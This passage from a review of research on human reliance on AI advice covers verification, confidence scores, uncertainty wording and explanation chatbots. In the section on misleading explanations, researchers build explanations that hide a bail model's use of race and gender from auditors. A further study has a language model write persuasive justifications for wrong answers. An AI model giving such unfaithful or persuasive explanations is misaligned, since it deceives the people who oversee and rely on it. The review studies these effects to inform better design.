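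The effort and verification accounts are compatible, but they predict different effects of higher pay when an explanation cannot be checked. The effort account predicts that people would study the explanation more carefully, while Fok and Weld's verification account predicts that this extra care would not make them better at spotting wrong answers.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) provides some evidence that helping people verify AI answers improves their judgment of which to trust. The study showed 21 crowd workers pairs of AI answers, one good and one limited, and asked which they trusted more. It then added truthful notes that listed supporting passages, linked claims to sources or named missing topics. Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

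However, the notes spared the workers much of the checking. A limited answer could come with a statement that it had "no traceable origin", which gave anyone who believed it an obvious reason to prefer the other answer. A false note might have been just as effective. Six of the 21 workers made 60% of the judgements. Even with the notes, workers did not prefer the better answer in nearly half the comparisons, sometimes because the other was clearer or more practical.

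### Misleading explanations

The content of an explanation can matter a great deal, even when the explanation is false. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two facts the students most wanted.

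They then wrote three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
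| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are very large. They also suggest that people respond to an explanation's content and not just its presence, since all the students saw the same kind of rules and responded to what the rules mentioned.

The misleading explanations were possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race, as balance could for income in the example of the bank's retrained model. In the experiment, all three explanations matched the model's outputs in more than 97% of test cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this match "fidelity", which differs from faithfulness because it doesn't show which facts the model used.

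Such an explanation can also be consistent, because it is a fixed list of rules that treats defendants with the same relevant facts alike. If a bank gave Nadia and Tom matching letters of this kind, an auditor who tested only for stability would find nothing wrong. Conflicting letters would at least have given someone who saw both a reason to investigate.

The students were less easily misled when they could ask questions. In another test, six of them could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one then trusted it. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, but this kind of tool lets users look for what an explanation omits.

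Language models can produce persuasive reasons for almost any answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each. Every question came with an answer and an explanation that a language model had written to support it. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

| Main basis for the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
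|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

About 65% of ratings fell into the first row, where trust was almost the same for right and wrong answers. But people probably relied on the explanation mainly when they couldn't judge the answer themselves, so we should expect some of this similarity. The experiment also measured trust with a questionnaire and didn't test whether people would have used the answers. The researchers also removed the explanations that an automated judge rated least trustworthy, which left a more persuasive set than a model would normally produce.

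People trusted wrong answers less on easy questions than on hard ones, by about one point on the scale. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because answers to easy questions are easier to check. Fan and colleagues also found that explanations were most persuasive when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Their ranking of particular styles is less reliable because it covers 126 combinations, some of which would rank near the top by chance.

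### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. One had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. According to Spillner and colleagues, the designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

Over-reliance may fall only because people follow all advice less often. If a new procedure halved how often the loan officer with 100 files switched to the model's answer, she would accept 14 of the 40 right recommendations instead of 28, and 3 of the 10 wrong ones instead of 6. She would over-rely half as often, but her accuracy would fall from 77% to 66%.

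The dropout study raises the same concern. Participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed, perhaps because they had become attached to it. That would protect them from wrong advice but also keep them from benefiting from correct advice. But Spillner and colleagues report that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI in a 2019 study by Green and Chen.

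Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself. Everyone in the bird and dropout studies did so, but those in the dropout study still switched to wrong advice 34% of the time and to right advice only 48% of the time.

### Confidence as a number

A confidence score can help people decide whether to follow a model in each case. Suppose the bank's model is 95% confident on 75 files and 55% confident on the other 25, and is right at those rates. It will get 85 of the 100 right on average. If the loan officer can judge the 25 uncertain files with 70% accuracy, she should use her own judgment on those and follow the model on the rest. That would raise the average to about 89, because she would rely less on the model only where she is more accurate.

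The gain depends on the scores being accurate and the officer knowing her own ability. If the model were right on only 50% of the files it scored at 95% confidence, relying on the score would lead her to accept many more mistakes. The score also can't help her identify the individual errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Experimental results are mixed. In a 2020 income study of confidence and trust calibration, Zhang and colleagues found that even the best combination of person and AI did slightly worse than the AI alone. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But no group saw only the AI's answer, so showing the confidence may not have caused the improvement.

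Bansal and colleagues also varied how much the AI explained according to its confidence. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also explained the alternative. There were hints that people then agreed with the AI more when they should and less when they shouldn't, but they were not significantly more accurate than with other explanations. In the pilot study, explaining both possible answers every time had reduced over-reliance compared with explaining one, but people did slightly better overall with only one explanation.

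### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also begin an answer with "I'm not sure". In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested this with six people, who answered quiz questions with help from ChatGPT. Half of ChatGPT's answers were right, and each came with a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

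| | Without "I'm not sure" | With "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the source | 30% | 70% |
| Accepted answers with a matching source | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Accepted answers with an unrelated source | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The warning phrase seems to have prompted people to check. But people accepted fewer answers of both kinds, by four decisions out of 60 with a matching source and six out of 60 with an unrelated one. A difference of two decisions is far too small to show that people became more discerning. Sohn and colleagues also did not report results separately for right and wrong answers, so we cannot tell whether over-reliance fell.

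In their results, people who opened the source accepted 58% of answers when it matched and 16% when it was unrelated. Combined with the overall rates, this implies that people who did not open it accepted about 62% of answers with a matching source and nearly all those with an unrelated one. This difference is hard to explain, because people who did not open the source should have had no way to know whether it matched.

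### Conversational explanation tools

If a single explanation leaves questions unanswered, a tool that answers follow-up questions might help. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested several such tools on loan decisions. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applicants, deciding on each one before and after seeing advice from a model that was 70% accurate. One group saw no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. A third could use the same methods through a chatbot with fixed menus, and a fourth used a version of that chatbot that also prompted them to compare their own main reasons with the model's. The fifth could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

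| Tool | Final agreement with the model | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

All four tools made people more likely to abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one. The effect was largest for the GPT-4 chatbot, whose users kept only 11% of their right answers when the model's advice was wrong. RAIR also rose, but only the menu chatbot's increase was statistically significant. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group did worse on average than the model alone.

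The model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person's RSR is based on at most three decisions. But that small number doesn't explain the large gap between the groups.

People spent the most time with the GPT-4 chatbot but seem to have learned the least about the model from it. In the study by He and colleagues, the three facts that participants considered most important matched SHAP's ranking less well among users of the GPT-4 chatbot than among users of the other tools. The researchers suggest that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding. The prompts that asked people to reconsider their own reasons did not solve the problem either, since people who received them kept only 26% of their right answers.

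### Professionals and experienced users

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowd workers, and people doing their own jobs may respond differently. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Doctors and loan officers know more about their tasks and have more to lose from a mistake, so both the effort and verification accounts imply that they would check AI advice better.

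The clinical results cited in these studies are less encouraging about explanations. In one study listed by Bansal and colleagues, people predicting low blood oxygen scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI and its explanations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.81. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites work by Du and colleagues in a clinical setting, where people accepted recommendations at about the same rate whether the explanations were based on features or examples. Neither result involved persuasive text from a language model. The law students who judged the bail model had relevant training but were not yet practising.

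Experience with AI, as distinct from expertise in the task, may mainly make people more sceptical. In the dropout study, people with such experience switched to wrong advice less often than those without it (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also switched to right advice slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%). Answering before seeing the AI's advice may have a similar effect in medicine. Spillner and colleagues describe a clinical imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who did this were less likely to agree with the AI. A hospital considering this procedure would need to know how much of the lost agreement was with wrong advice.
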